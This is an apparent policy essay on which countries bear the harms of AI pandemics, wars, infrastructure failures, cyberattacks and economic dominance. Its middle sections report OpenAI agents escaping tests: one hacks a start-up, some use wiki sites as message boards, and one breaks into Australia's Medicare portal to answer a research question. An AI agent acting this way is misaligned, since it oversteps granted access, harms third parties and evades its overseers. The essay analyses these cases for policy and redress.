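Murray, Lopez and colleagues (2006), in *Estimation of potential global pandemic influenza mortality*, collected death records from every country that kept good ones during the 1918–20 influenza pandemic. They found that death rates varied more than 30-fold between countries, and that income per head explained much of the difference. They then used a regression of excess deaths on income and distance from the equator to estimate that a similar pandemic in 2004 would have killed about 62 million people, 96% of them in the developing world. Rich countries had roughly 15% of the world's people, so their death rate would have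 been about 27% of the average, which makes the unshared portion for the rich world as a whole about 73%.

That figure depends heavily on how much protection wealth gives. The epidemiologist Neil Ferguson, quoted in CIDRAP's *Study*, pointed out that the method implies a death rate in developed countries only a third of the 1918 rate, and called this "perhaps a rather optimistic conclusion". If their death rate were three times as high, the unshared portion would fall to about 26%.

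The death records are also unreliable. *Deaths Associated with Influenza Pandemic of 1918–19, Japan* (Chandra, 2013) used population counts from Japan's prefectures instead of death registers and estimated a population loss of about 2 million, or 3.6–3.7%. Estimates from the registers had ranged from 257,000 to 481,000. Japan was the most industrialised country in Asia, yet by this estimate it fared about as badly as other parts of the continent. This weakens the case that income protected people in 1918, at least in Asia.

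The evidence from Covid-19 is better, and it is less reassuring for rich countries. Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues (2022), in *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*, estimated 14.83 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, nearly three times the official count of Covid-19 deaths. Excess deaths are deaths above the number expected from past trends. The measure includes people who died because hospitals were full, and it doesn't depend on how many people a country tested. The table compares some national estimates with each country's approximate share of world population.

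| Country | Excess deaths, 2020–21 | Share of world excess deaths | Share of world population | Unshared portion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 4.74 million | 32.0% | 17.8% | −80% |
| Russia | 1.07 million | 7.2% | 1.8% | −290% |
| Indonesia | 1.03 million | 6.9% | 3.5% | −100% |
| United States | 932,000 | 6.3% | 4.2% | −50% |
| Germany | 122,000 | 0.8% | 1.1% | 22% |

If American AI had caused a pandemic with this pattern of deaths, Americans would have died at one and a half times the average world rate. The United States had a much higher death rate than Germany, despite its money, laboratories and famous hospitals. *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic*, which gives a higher world total of 18.2 million, also found very high death rates in parts of Italy and several southern American states. Australia, Japan and New Zealand had few or no excess deaths over the two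 years.

Doctors identified the first COVID-19 cases in Wuhan, but the WHO's Western Pacific region, where most people are Chinese, had almost no excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. If a Chinese AI had caused the same pandemic, China's unshared portion at the end of 2021 would have been close to 100%. That figure would have overstated how well China escaped the pandemic, because infections surged when the government dropped its strict controls in December 2022.

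Rich countries as a group lost about the same share of their people to the COVID-19 pandemic as the rest of the world. The Pan American Health Organization's *14.9 million excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* attributes 15% of the deaths to high-income countries, which have about 16% of the world's people. Middle-income countries accounted for 81% and low-income countries for only 4%. The low-income figure is the least certain because only 6 of the 47 countries in the WHO's Africa region could supply monthly death counts. Msemburi and colleagues had to estimate most of the rest from factors such as income, reported cases and rates of heart disease. *Global Excess Mortality during COVID-19 Pandemic*, which pooled 20 earlier studies, shows rich countries faring better, with about 76 excess deaths per 100,000 people compared with 150 in upper-middle-income countries.

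Age explains much of the contrast with the projection from 1918. Covid-19 was most dangerous to old people, and rich countries have more of them. In a normal year, Germany has almost 2.5 times as many deaths as Iran, though their populations are about the same size. Msemburi and colleagues therefore also compare excess deaths with the number normally expected in each country. By that measure, Peru was hit hardest, with 97% more deaths than expected, and the United States was not among the 25 worst-hit countries. An engineered disease that killed both young and old would remove the advantage that poor countries get from having younger populations, and the distribution of deaths might then be closer to the 1918 projection.

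COVID-19 vaccines came too late to prevent many of the deaths in rich countries. Excess deaths in the Americas peaked in January 2021, when vaccination had barely begun. Poorer countries had to wait longer for doses, and Msemburi and colleagues note that infections outpaced vaccination in many populous countries that had escaped the worst of 2020. India's catastrophic wave came in the middle of 2021. A faster-spreading disease could do most of its damage before anyone had a vaccine, which would make early access to vaccines less valuable.

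Recovery hasn't clearly favoured richer countries either. WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026) estimates 22.1 million excess deaths from 2020 to 2023 and describes the Americas as the hardest-hit region. Many lower-income regions have regained their earlier life expectancy, while many higher-income countries have not.

### A war that AI starts or widens

Armed forces may let AI interpret sensor data and recommend or launch a response. If the AI mistakes an exercise for an attack and responds with force, the other side's systems may respond in turn before commanders on either side understand what happened. *The Loss of Control Playbook* describes such a scenario, in which an AI misreads Chinese manoeuvres and launches drones that jam communications. Both sides then mobilise AI-directed systems, and the conflict disrupts trade routes. The paper gives a cost of $1 trillion to $10 trillion,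 based on estimates for a war between the United States and China over Taiwan. The wide range reflects uncertainty about where such a war would stop. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, also raises concerns about errors in AI that helps control nuclear weapons.

In a limited war, most of the dead would come from the countries where the fighting took place. A war over Taiwan could kill many Taiwanese and Chinese, and perhaps Japanese and Filipinos, without any bombs reaching the American mainland. The American share of the harm could be even smaller if the United States only supplied the AI, for example to one side in a war between India and Pakistan.

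Nuclear weapons could change this, even for countries outside the war, because burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it would spread around the world and block sunlight for years. In 2022, researchers combined models of climate, crops and fisheries to estimate how many people would starve after a week-long nuclear war. They assumed that countries would stop trading food, use up their stocks in the first year and give half of their animal feed to people. The table shows the change in calories available as food in the second year, compared with 2010.

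| Country | India–Pakistan war, 5 million tonnes of soot | India–Pakistan war, 27 million tonnes | India–Pakistan war, 47 million tonnes | US–Russia war, 150 million tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | +70.8% | −32.7% | −78.9% | −99.1% |
| China | −2.1% | −59.8% | −81.5% | −99.6% |
| India | −1.4% | +2.7% | −17.8% | −65.0% |
| Pakistan | −1.4% | +21.6% | −16.0% | −83.6% |
| France | +58.8% | +28.2% | +10.8% | −99.0% |
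| United Kingdom | +30.7% | −27.0% | −72.1% | −94.4% |
| World | +13.5% | −17.4% | −36.7% | −77.1% |

In the smallest nuclear war scenario, 100 weapons of about the size used on Hiroshima would kill 27 million people directly and leave another 255 million without food. Americans would have more to eat than before, because the United States normally feeds much of its maize and soya to animals and could give it to people instead. Nearly all of the harm would fall on other countries.

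If the same two countries used 500 larger weapons, they could produce 47 million tonnes of soot. The bombs would kill 164 million people, and about 2.5 billion more would be without food. American food supplies would fall by 79%, compared with 18% in India and 16% in Pakistan, because the cooling is worst in the middle and high latitudes of the northern hemisphere. The Indian and Pakistani figures leave out the destruction of farms, roads and cities there. Americans would still lose a far larger share of their food than the world average, and the American unshared portion would almost certainly be negative.

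Rich neighbours could also fare very differently. In that war, France would still have slightly more food than in 2010, while Britain would lose nearly three-quarters of its food. After a war between the United States and Russia, Australia would do better than almost any other country because its people could live largely on wheat that copes well with the cooling. In most other countries, less than a quarter of the population would survive to the end of the second year. About 5.3 billion people would be without food.

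Many of these deaths would depend on what governments did after the war. If people ate all the animal feed, wasted nothing at home and shared food evenly across the world, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot. The projections also assume that farmers don't switch to hardier crops or find other sources of food, which probably makes the projections too pessimistic. But they leave out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, radioactive contamination and crop damage from extra ultraviolet light.

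### Failures of power, payments and food supply

An AI that helps run a power grid could make a serious error, or attackers could use AI to disable the grid. A long blackout would kill people mainly by cutting off services that need electricity. Water pumps would stop first in places without backup power, and petrol stations couldn't pump fuel for lorries or hospital generators. Shops would lose their refrigeration and couldn't take card payments. Few people would die if engineers restored power in a day, but cities may run short of food and clean water if repairs take months.

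*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* reports that organisations are using AI in more high-risk settings and that the risks of failure, misjudgement and overreliance are growing. The 272 experts also named finance among the sectors most vulnerable to AI. But no AI failure has yet shut down a country's power or payments for months, so the evidence on who would die from such a failure is much weaker than it is for pandemics.

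A rich country has more engineers and spare parts and can pay more for imported food and fuel, but its people also depend more on electronic payments and on food that travels a long way. A farming village in Malawi that uses cash and draws water by hand might hardly notice a payments failure that paralysed London. It would be in much more danger if the failure stopped deliveries of fertiliser or medicine.

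Food imports are a clearer weakness. If every country had kept its own food in 2010, that year's harvests could have supported only about 95% of the world's people. Some 350 million would have been left without enough to eat, more than in the smallest nuclear war scenario above, which also assumed that people ate half of the animal feed. Countries in Africa and the Middle East that rely on imported food would suffer severely. An AI-related breakdown of shipping or payments would probably stop only part of the trade, and for less time, so 350 million is closer to a worst case than a forecast.

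Outside help could speed up recovery. Tran points to the European Union's Civil Protection Mechanism, which obliges member states to share resources and coordinate relief in emergencies. Most poor countries have no neighbours rich enough to offer help on that scale. Tran also expects governments facing a sudden crisis to be tempted to act alone, so even a rich country's allies might not share their spare equipment.

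### How a local disaster becomes global

It is hard to keep a disease out of a country because a few infected travellers can start an epidemic. In the simplest model of an outbreak, each infected person infects R others on average. If R is greater than 1, the chance that one imported case dies out without starting an epidemic is 1/R, or one-half when R is 2. But if ten infected people arrive separately, the chance that all ten cases die out is (1/2)^10, or about 0.1%. A border closure that stopped nine of the ten would still leave an even chance of an epidemic. To do better, the country would have to stop nearly everyone, or reduce R below 1 by finding and isolating the sick.

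Countries that keep a disease out may only be delaying its arrival. *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates* found that 20 countries and territories had fewer deaths than expected in 2020. In 2021, only New Zealand and Barbados did. Delay can still save many lives if a country uses the time to vaccinate its people.

No country can keep soot out of its airspace. Once enough soot reaches the upper atmosphere, only stored food, hardier crops and a favourable climate can protect a country. Food shortages then spread further through trade. The United States and Russia are major food exporters, and if their harvests failed, they would probably keep what was left for themselves. Countries that import food could go hungry even if their own crops were unharmed.

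Software failures can cross borders without anything physical moving. If banks in many countries use the same AI model, a single fault could stop all of them at once. Separate systems and staff who can take over by hand would help contain the failure, but they cost money even when nothing goes wrong.

A developer nation that expects a disaster to stay abroad therefore has to consider the chance that it won't. Suppose an engineered disease would kill 10 million people, all of them abroad, if health workers contained it, and 100 million people, spread evenly around the world, if they failed. With a 10% chance of failure, the expected toll is 9 million deaths from the contained outbreak and 10 million from the global one. The unshared portion is therefore 9 of the 19 million, or 47%, even though the disease has a 90% chance of staying abroad. That portion would be 91% if the chance of failure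 were 1%, and 9% if it were 50%.

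## Misuse and accidents abroad

AI from one country has already broken into computers in another, though AI has not caused a pandemic or a nuclear war. Such break-ins are common enough that governments have begun to count them. Harm can reach other countries when people misuse a model over the internet, when a model does things nobody asked for, or when a company publishes a model for anyone to download.

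### How the harm crosses a border

Anyone with an internet connection can use an AI model to harm people in another country. A criminal can pay an American company for access to a model, use it to find weaknesses in a Chilean port's network, break in, and demand a ransom to undo the damage. Chile's police can't search the company's records or close the criminal's account. The company can do both, but only if it notices the attack, and users can lie about where they are. State hackers can use the same models, and they have more money and patience.

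Accidents are newer than misuse. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser, and it may do so in ways its makers never allowed. Science Media Centre's *OpenAI agent hacks startup by itself* collects experts' reactions to one such case from July 2026, in which an agent went beyond a test, reached the open web and hacked a start-up. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) describes another case, in which a swarm of OpenAI agents took over a German wiki. OpenAI admitted that its agents had been using wiki sites as message boards.

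Where such an accident happens depends more on the agent's task than on where its developer is based. An agent answering a question about German railways will probably end up on German servers. Companies train agents on questions about the whole world, so these accidents can happen in any country that hosts websites, including countries where the company has no customers.

### Open weights as an irreversible export of risk

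A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private and sell access, so they can watch for abuse, ban users, add safeguards or switch a model off. Many Chinese developers publish theirs. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can offer a safer version but can't make anyone delete the old one. Users can also retrain the model so that it stops refusing harmful requests.

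When a company in one country publishes a model's weights, no government can later reverse that decision. Suppose a model turns out, three months after its release, to be very good at helping people break into banks, and banks need three years to repair the weaknesses it can find. A company that only sold access could end the abuse after three months, but if it had published the weights, the abuse could continue for the full three years.

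Defenders of open release have two good replies. If an equally capable model is already free to download, releasing another gives attackers little they didn't already have, so most of the added danger comes from the first release at each level of ability. Open models are also the only ones that no foreign company or government can take away, and a hospital in Nairobi can use them to check its own network.

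Some of the harm from open weights can fall on the country that releases them, since a criminal in Moscow can use a Chinese model against Shanghai as easily as against São Paulo. The harm also comes with a delay. If Chinese models trail the American frontier by about eight months, as CAISI estimated, attackers can download free models roughly as capable as the best private ones were eight months earlier.

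### The Medicare breach of June 2026

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the online portal where Services Australia publishes statistics. The agency runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

*OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of how the breaches happened. The company was training and testing an experimental model that it never meant to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. To teach the model to find and interpret public statistics, OpenAI gave it research questions on many subjects. The model had trouble finding the answer to one of them, about how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria.

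The model tried to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and failed. It then found a way to make the Medicare portal's server run commands sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read internal files and source code, retrieved credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the server. OpenAI says the model was still looking for the figure on skin medicines.

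The same review of past activity found incidents involving three other Australian bodies. At the Victorian Department of Health, agents found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve survey totals and settings from a reporting system. At the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, a model obtained job logs and configuration data through a public mapping tool. At the Institute of Health and Welfare, agents tried and failed to get around the access controls, then apparently downloaded only public material. OpenAI says none of these incidents exposed individuals' records.

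Australia learned of the breach slowly. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the Medicare portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally | 54 |
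| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips at 2.42 a.m. | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the weakness is real | 88 |
| 19 September | The news has reached the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator | 92 |

OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because the July hack had prompted it to review billions of training and evaluation runs. MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026) reports that on 5 September the company promised to share a framework for reporting attacks by escaped agents and said it was working with dozens of government agencies. By then OpenAI had known about the breach for more than three weeks but had not told Services Australia.

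The email to Services Australia was also wrong, or at least incomplete, on one point. It said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but OpenAI's public statement at the end of the month said the model had retrieved some. An agency would want to know that when deciding how urgently to change its passwords.

### Australia's response

Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach at the United Nations General Assembly in New York on 23 September. Albanese had already complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026) quotes Albanese calling the notification late and the manner of it "unacceptable".

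The next day the government published the terms of a rapid review. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Terms of Reference* covered what AI companies should have to report and to whom, how agencies should pass that information on, and whether existing offences and penalties were enough to deter such incidents. Ministers also ordered departments to check the security of outdated systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026), and began moving sensitive Medicare data to new platforms.

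OpenAI and Anthropic declined to send executives to an Australian Senate hearing on 1 October, citing short notice, and the Senate cancelled it. Both appeared before a joint committee on AI five days later. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised there. When asked why the company had written to a technical inbox, Kwon said staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and wanted to reach their technical counterparts.

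The review made 18 recommendations, which the government published and accepted on 10 November without releasing the full report. The main ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), are that the government should consider requiring companies to report AI safety incidents within a fixed time, look at legal protections for people who disclose incidents and near misses, and consider a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm. Albanese promised a regulator able to impose large penalties, with legislation to follow in 2027. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports that the rules would also require independent evaluation of frontier models.

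OpenAI restricted its research models' network access, blocked live internet access in some settings and expanded its monitoring. Kwon told the committee that the company would now report such incidents immediately and had a system for intervening at once when agents acted without authority. OpenAI also promised an Australian task force. These measures probably make a repeat less likely, but until Australia has its regulator, no one there can check how well they work.

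### What the breach shows about notice and redress

The direct harm was small. Nobody lost money or medical care, and OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen anyone's medical records. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes Albanese describing the direct implications as "minor", while warning that a similar incident elsewhere might be more serious. The harm was mostly the time officials spent investigating and repairing the system. Almost all of it fell on Australia, so the unshared portion was close to 100%.

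The breach is more useful as a test of what happens when a company discovers that its AI has attacked a foreign government. Australia had not bought or licensed the model or allowed it into the country, so banning it would have made no difference. The Australian government learned of the attack when the company chose to write to it.

A legal deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) says new Australian laws already give companies 72 hours to disclose an intrusion, and the government may extend a similar rule to AI companies whose products cause one. OpenAI took 29 days to disclose the breach after discovering it on 12 August. But the breach had already gone undetected for 54 days, and a deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened that period. Only better monitoring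 inside OpenAI could have found the breach sooner. Australia was also responsible for some of the delay, since officials took nine days to get the news from the inbox to the prime minister's office.

Australia got an apology, a task force and computing credits as redress. The Guardian reported that OpenAI will face no criminal penalties, and Albanese would not say whether the June breach would have broken the proposed laws.

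Australia also has more influence over American AI companies than most countries do. OpenAI is a partner in a planned 612-megawatt data centre in Sydney, and Anthropic is a partner in a planned 2.16-gigawatt one in Queensland. Both projects were still waiting for official approval when the news broke. A country with no data centre to approve and few paying customers would have much less to bargain with. Even Australia has to consider how the US government will react, because its earlier rules on social media and news angered the Trump administration. Henry Fraser, a technology law researcher in Queensland, thinks the Australian government has decided that responding to public concern at home is worth the risk of a backlash.

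### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

Deliberate attacks are a larger problem than accidents. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) says the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to private ones. The centre thought the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones but not new in kind, and that ordinary good security would have stopped nearly all of those it had seen.

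Japan has the clearest numbers. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), its privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate rose about eightfold, from six or seven to about 52. Officials think many of the breaches involved AI, but nobody has established how many. A single break-in at a supplier can lead each of its customers to file a report, so attacks may have increased less than reports did.

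In the United States, the FBI warned on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, but it gave no count of them (Newsweek, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*, 2026). *Critical Infrastructure AI Threat Rises in Australia* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, recorded more than 1,500 incidents in 2025–26, up 20% on the year before. The agency sent out more than 4,400 warnings, up 80%. The Australian financial year ends in June, so these figures predate the autumn rise.

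### Whether developer nations suffer more or less

These figures don't show whether Americans and Chinese suffer more from AI-assisted attacks than other people do. Japan counts reports that organisations send to a privacy regulator, Australia counts incidents that reach an intelligence agency, and Britain and the FBI describe a trend. Differences in the numbers per person would mostly reflect differences in reporting rules. Countries that keep no such records, including many poor ones, would look safe.

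Attackers who want money have good reasons to target Americans, because American companies can pay larger ransoms and many systems in the United States are connected to the internet. If the country suffered a quarter of the world's financial losses from such attacks, in line with its share of world output, its loss per head would be about six times the world average and its unshared portion would be about −500%. Dollar losses overstate the harm to Americans, though, since a dollar matters less to richer people. If everyone lost the same fraction of their income and harm were measured by that fraction, the unshared portion would be zero.

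American and Chinese state hackers would be unlikely to attack power stations in their own countries, so the harm a developer nation's state hackers cause falls on other countries almost by definition. But the United States and China are obvious targets for each other, so they may well suffer more than neutral countries do from the two nations' AI taken together.

### Unequal defence

Models that help attackers find software flaws can also help defenders repair them. Defenders who get a model first can fix the flaws before anyone exploits them. But if attackers in Lagos and São Paulo have the model and the local hospitals don't, those hospitals are worse off than before it existed.

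A country's losses depend on how often people attack it and how long each flaw stays open there. Suppose a model developed in the US reveals a flaw in software used worldwide, and attacks do the same damage per person each day in every country that hasn't fixed it. If Americans repair their systems in 10 days and everyone else takes 40, the harm per American is about 26% of the world average, so the unshared portion is 74%. But if Americans' wealth also leads attackers to strike them four times as often, the two effects cancel and the unshared portion is zero.

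When countries use the same software, early access in one helps the others too. In October 2026 security researchers used OpenAI and Google models to find two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that PHP's developers released patches on 21 October. Anyone could install them without having used the models. Several Australian government websites still went offline while staff rushed to apply the patches.

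Software that one country writes for itself gets no such help from defenders abroad. An American bank with the best model will look for flaws in its own systems and in common software like PHP. It has no reason to examine the Medicare statistics portal, where a flaw remained until an agent found it by accident. Every tax office, water company and hospital group has some software of this kind, and somebody has to check it with a model at least as good as the attackers'.

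The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports that credits from a $1 billion fund for protecting essential services have so far gone mostly to users in the United States, where OpenAI is based. OpenAI will now use some of the credits to support its work with the Australian government, after a breach that made headlines in many countries. The security practice that the British centre recommends costs little compared with a frontier model, but it takes trained staff, and poor countries have fewer of them.

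### The Mythos episode

Events in the first half of 2026 showed how quickly other countries could lose access to the best defensive tool. Anthropic had built Mythos, a model with unusually strong cybersecurity abilities. It withheld Mythos from the public and gave it to selected partners so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had anything comparable. The public got a more limited version called Fable.

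Winter-Levy (2026) reports in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* that Anthropic announced it would extend Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, in June, the US government ordered the company to end all foreign access to both Mythos and Fable. It also stopped OpenAI from releasing its newest model, GPT-5.6, to the public. It later lifted the restrictions on both companies.

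There is a serious security case for such an order. Attackers can exploit the same flaws that a model finds for repair, and each additional organisation with access adds a risk that a spy will steal an account or a dishonest employee will sell one. Foreign intelligence services might also use the model against the United States. A delay can also help every country, because if defenders in one country quietly repair widely used software first, the repairs reach other countries before the attackers' tools do. Open models are about eight months behind the frontier, so a restriction might give defenders roughly that long.

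The excluded countries can make a strong case that the delay helps only those who can use the model during it. A British hospital or an Australian ministry that loses access can't use the model to check its own software during those eight months, so it has no head start on attackers when an equivalent open model appears. Criminals may not have to wait at all. The British centre's report mentions illegally resold access, which an order to an American company may do little to stop. An order based on location or nationality also shuts out a friendly government's cyber agency while letting a criminal in Ohio keep using Fable.

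The order also conflicts with Australia's plans for independent evaluation. Its AI Safety Institute is supposed to test frontier models, but it can't test a model that Washington forbids the company to share. The order makes planning harder for defenders too. A ministry that might lose a tool at two weeks' notice will hesitate to train its staff on it or build its security around it, even while it still has access.

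The case for restricting access is strongest in the first few months after a model appears, while its owners repair widely used software. The case for restricting vetted defenders in friendly countries is much weaker, because they add some risk of leaks but protect systems that no American will check. Winter-Levy expects allies to lobby for tiered access, with government agencies among the first to get it. Tiered access would answer many of the allies' complaints, but it would do less for non-partner countries, whose hospitals face the same attackers with fewer staff and older software. It would also leave the United States free to withdraw access, a power that matters for more than cyber security.

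## How an aligned AI could leave other nations subordinate

Other countries lost the use of Mythos in June 2026 without any AI malfunctioning, because the US government cut off foreign access. Aligned AI could harm them in the same way on a far larger scale. Alignment ensures only that an AI does what its controllers want, so it doesn't stop them from dominating everyone else.

Rendall and colleagues expect states and leaders to demand AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's. They also expect that states using AI to gain power will win influence from states that hold back, so even a government with modest aims would feel some pressure to join in. The group controlling the AI might be much smaller than a nation. If a dictator had an army and police force of obedient machines, the dictator's own citizens would also be subordinate and share the harm. If the government still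 answers to its voters, they keep a say that foreigners lack, and nearly all of the harm falls abroad.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country could gain a decisive strategic advantage without threatening anyone if its economy grew so much faster than other countries' economies that theirs became insignificant by comparison. Tom Davidson explores this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) and says he holds his conclusions lightly.

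Economies have typically doubled about every 30 years. If two economies grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between them stays the same, so the American economy, now about eight times the size of Britain's, would still be eight times the size after a century of equal growth. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially any work a human can, might change this. A country can't manufacture more people, but with AGI and good robots it could spend its income on machines that do people's work. Those machines would produce more income, which would pay for more machines, and the growth rate would keep rising.

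Davidson represents this with a hyperbolic equation:

Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t)

Here Y0 is a country's initial output, t is the time in years, and k sets how strongly an economy's size affects its growth. In this equation, an economy's growth rate at any moment is k times its output, so a country with twice the output grows twice as fast. The ratio between the two countries' outputs therefore rises over time, which further increases the difference in their growth rates.

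Suppose the leader starts with twice the follower's output and grows at 10% a year, while the follower grows at 5%.

| Years | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 9 | 20 | 1.82 | 11 |
| 9.9 | 200 | 1.98 | 101 |

By the last row the leader produces 99% of the two countries' output, although the follower's own output has almost doubled. The equation gives the leader infinite output in year ten, which is impossible, so it can apply only until energy, materials or the limits of technology slow growth. Davidson thinks that output would have to double every couple of years for one country to end up with nearly all of it, and that doubling within weeks may eventually be possible. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

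Trade makes it harder for one country to pull ahead. Countries that trade freely grow more like a single large economy, so their growth depends on the size of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If it stopped trading, the countries that produce the other 75% could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can stop trading and still outgrow the rest of the world. Davidson finds it plausible that the United States could reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar gain relative to everyone else would take the American share to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

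Even a country with 70% of world output would need things that others make. To produce advanced chips on its own, the United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about building the machines that print them. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might temporarily cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. The leader would still be ahead afterwards, and a country that could survive such a break could threaten one to demand terms of trade that preserved its lead. It could also withdraw from trade gradually and avoid most of the loss.

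The strongest objection is that followers can copy the leader's technologies, which is faster and cheaper than discovering them. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting existing technologies. Chinese engineers built the DeepSeek-R1 model partly with American training techniques. When OpenAI announced o1, an early model that reasoned at length before answering, it published a graph of how performance improved with more computation, and the graph alone made similar systems much easier to build. Followers can also train their models on the answers of a rented model, steal secrets, or buy a robot and take it apart.

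American companies would have good reason to help other nations. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so an American AI company could earn a great deal by, for instance, teaching German workers to build better robots in existing German factories. Those robots would be in Germany and could build the next generation there. To prevent this, the US government would have to forbid profitable sales and accept a lower national income in exchange for a larger share of world income.

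Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop other countries from copying it. An American-led bloc might make that effort by extending today's export controls on AI chips to keep AGI from authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in the United States might also make such an effort.

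Belonging to the winning bloc would only partly reassure Japan or Germany. If 51 of 100 equal players can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology such as democracy might hold the bloc together. But this depends on the leading country staying committed to that ideology, and its allies can't vote in its elections.

A country with a temporary lead could also make it permanent by claiming most of the solar system's energy. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so that country's economy would dwarf any confined to this planet. Other countries would normally catch up once the leader reached the limits of technology, but a leader that had claimed 90% of the energy in space by then could stay ahead indefinitely. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60%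 of that energy.

### RAND's model of a widening lead

Davidson's equation makes growth depend on size alone. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, breaks the process into parts. A decisive economic advantage is a lead that economic feedback keeps widening until no policy open to the follower can restore the balance. It makes the leader able to dominate, whether or not the leader intends to.

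Sytsma's model tracks the gaps between a leader and a follower in the quality of their AI, in how widely their economies use it (deployment), and in the hardware available to run it. A further gap, in ordinary capital such as factories, matters when investment is slow to respond. Once any temporary head start has ended and while hardware is plentiful, the main equations are:

- change in quality gap = λx × quality gap + β × deployment gap
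- change in deployment gap = λz × deployment gap + ρ × quality gap
- change in hardware gap = λh × hardware gap + μ × income gap

Each λ is the rate at which a gap grows or shrinks on its own. If λx is −0.14, copying halves the quality gap in about five years. If λx is positive, better AI helps its owners build still better AI, and the gap widens in what Sytsma calls an intelligence explosion. The other terms link the gaps. Wider use improves the AI (β), better AI spreads through the economy faster (ρ), and a richer country buys more hardware (μ). Scarce hardware limits how much AI a country can use.

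A lead can grow even if the follower is good at copying, because of a "flywheel" in which wider use improves the AI and better AI leads to wider use. The gap widens if this feedback (βρ) is stronger than the forces closing the gap (λxλz). In one of Sytsma's illustrations, β and ρ are both 0.9 and λx and λz are both −0.2, so βρ is 0.81, λxλz is 0.04 and the lead grows. In another, where AI progress stalls, βρ is 0.005, λxλz is 0.0625 and the lead fades. In a slower loop, the leader spends its extra income on data centres, uses more AI, learns from using it and earns still more.

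Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges and head starts of between three months and two years. The follower caught up in 21% of the simulations. In 51%, the leader's income per head reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the remaining 28%, the gap was growing slowly, and the leader was on average about 30% richer after 20 years.

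Sytsma then tested what would happen in the simulations that reached the hundredfold gap if the follower acted once the leader was five times as rich. Under "denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and other supplies. Under "containment", it tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table gives the results for the strongest version of each.

| Cause of the hundredfold gap | Simulations | Gap avoided by denial | Gap avoided by containment |
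|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | 1,942 | 11.5% | 0.8% |
| Hardware loop or flywheel | 82 | 92.8% | 19.3% |

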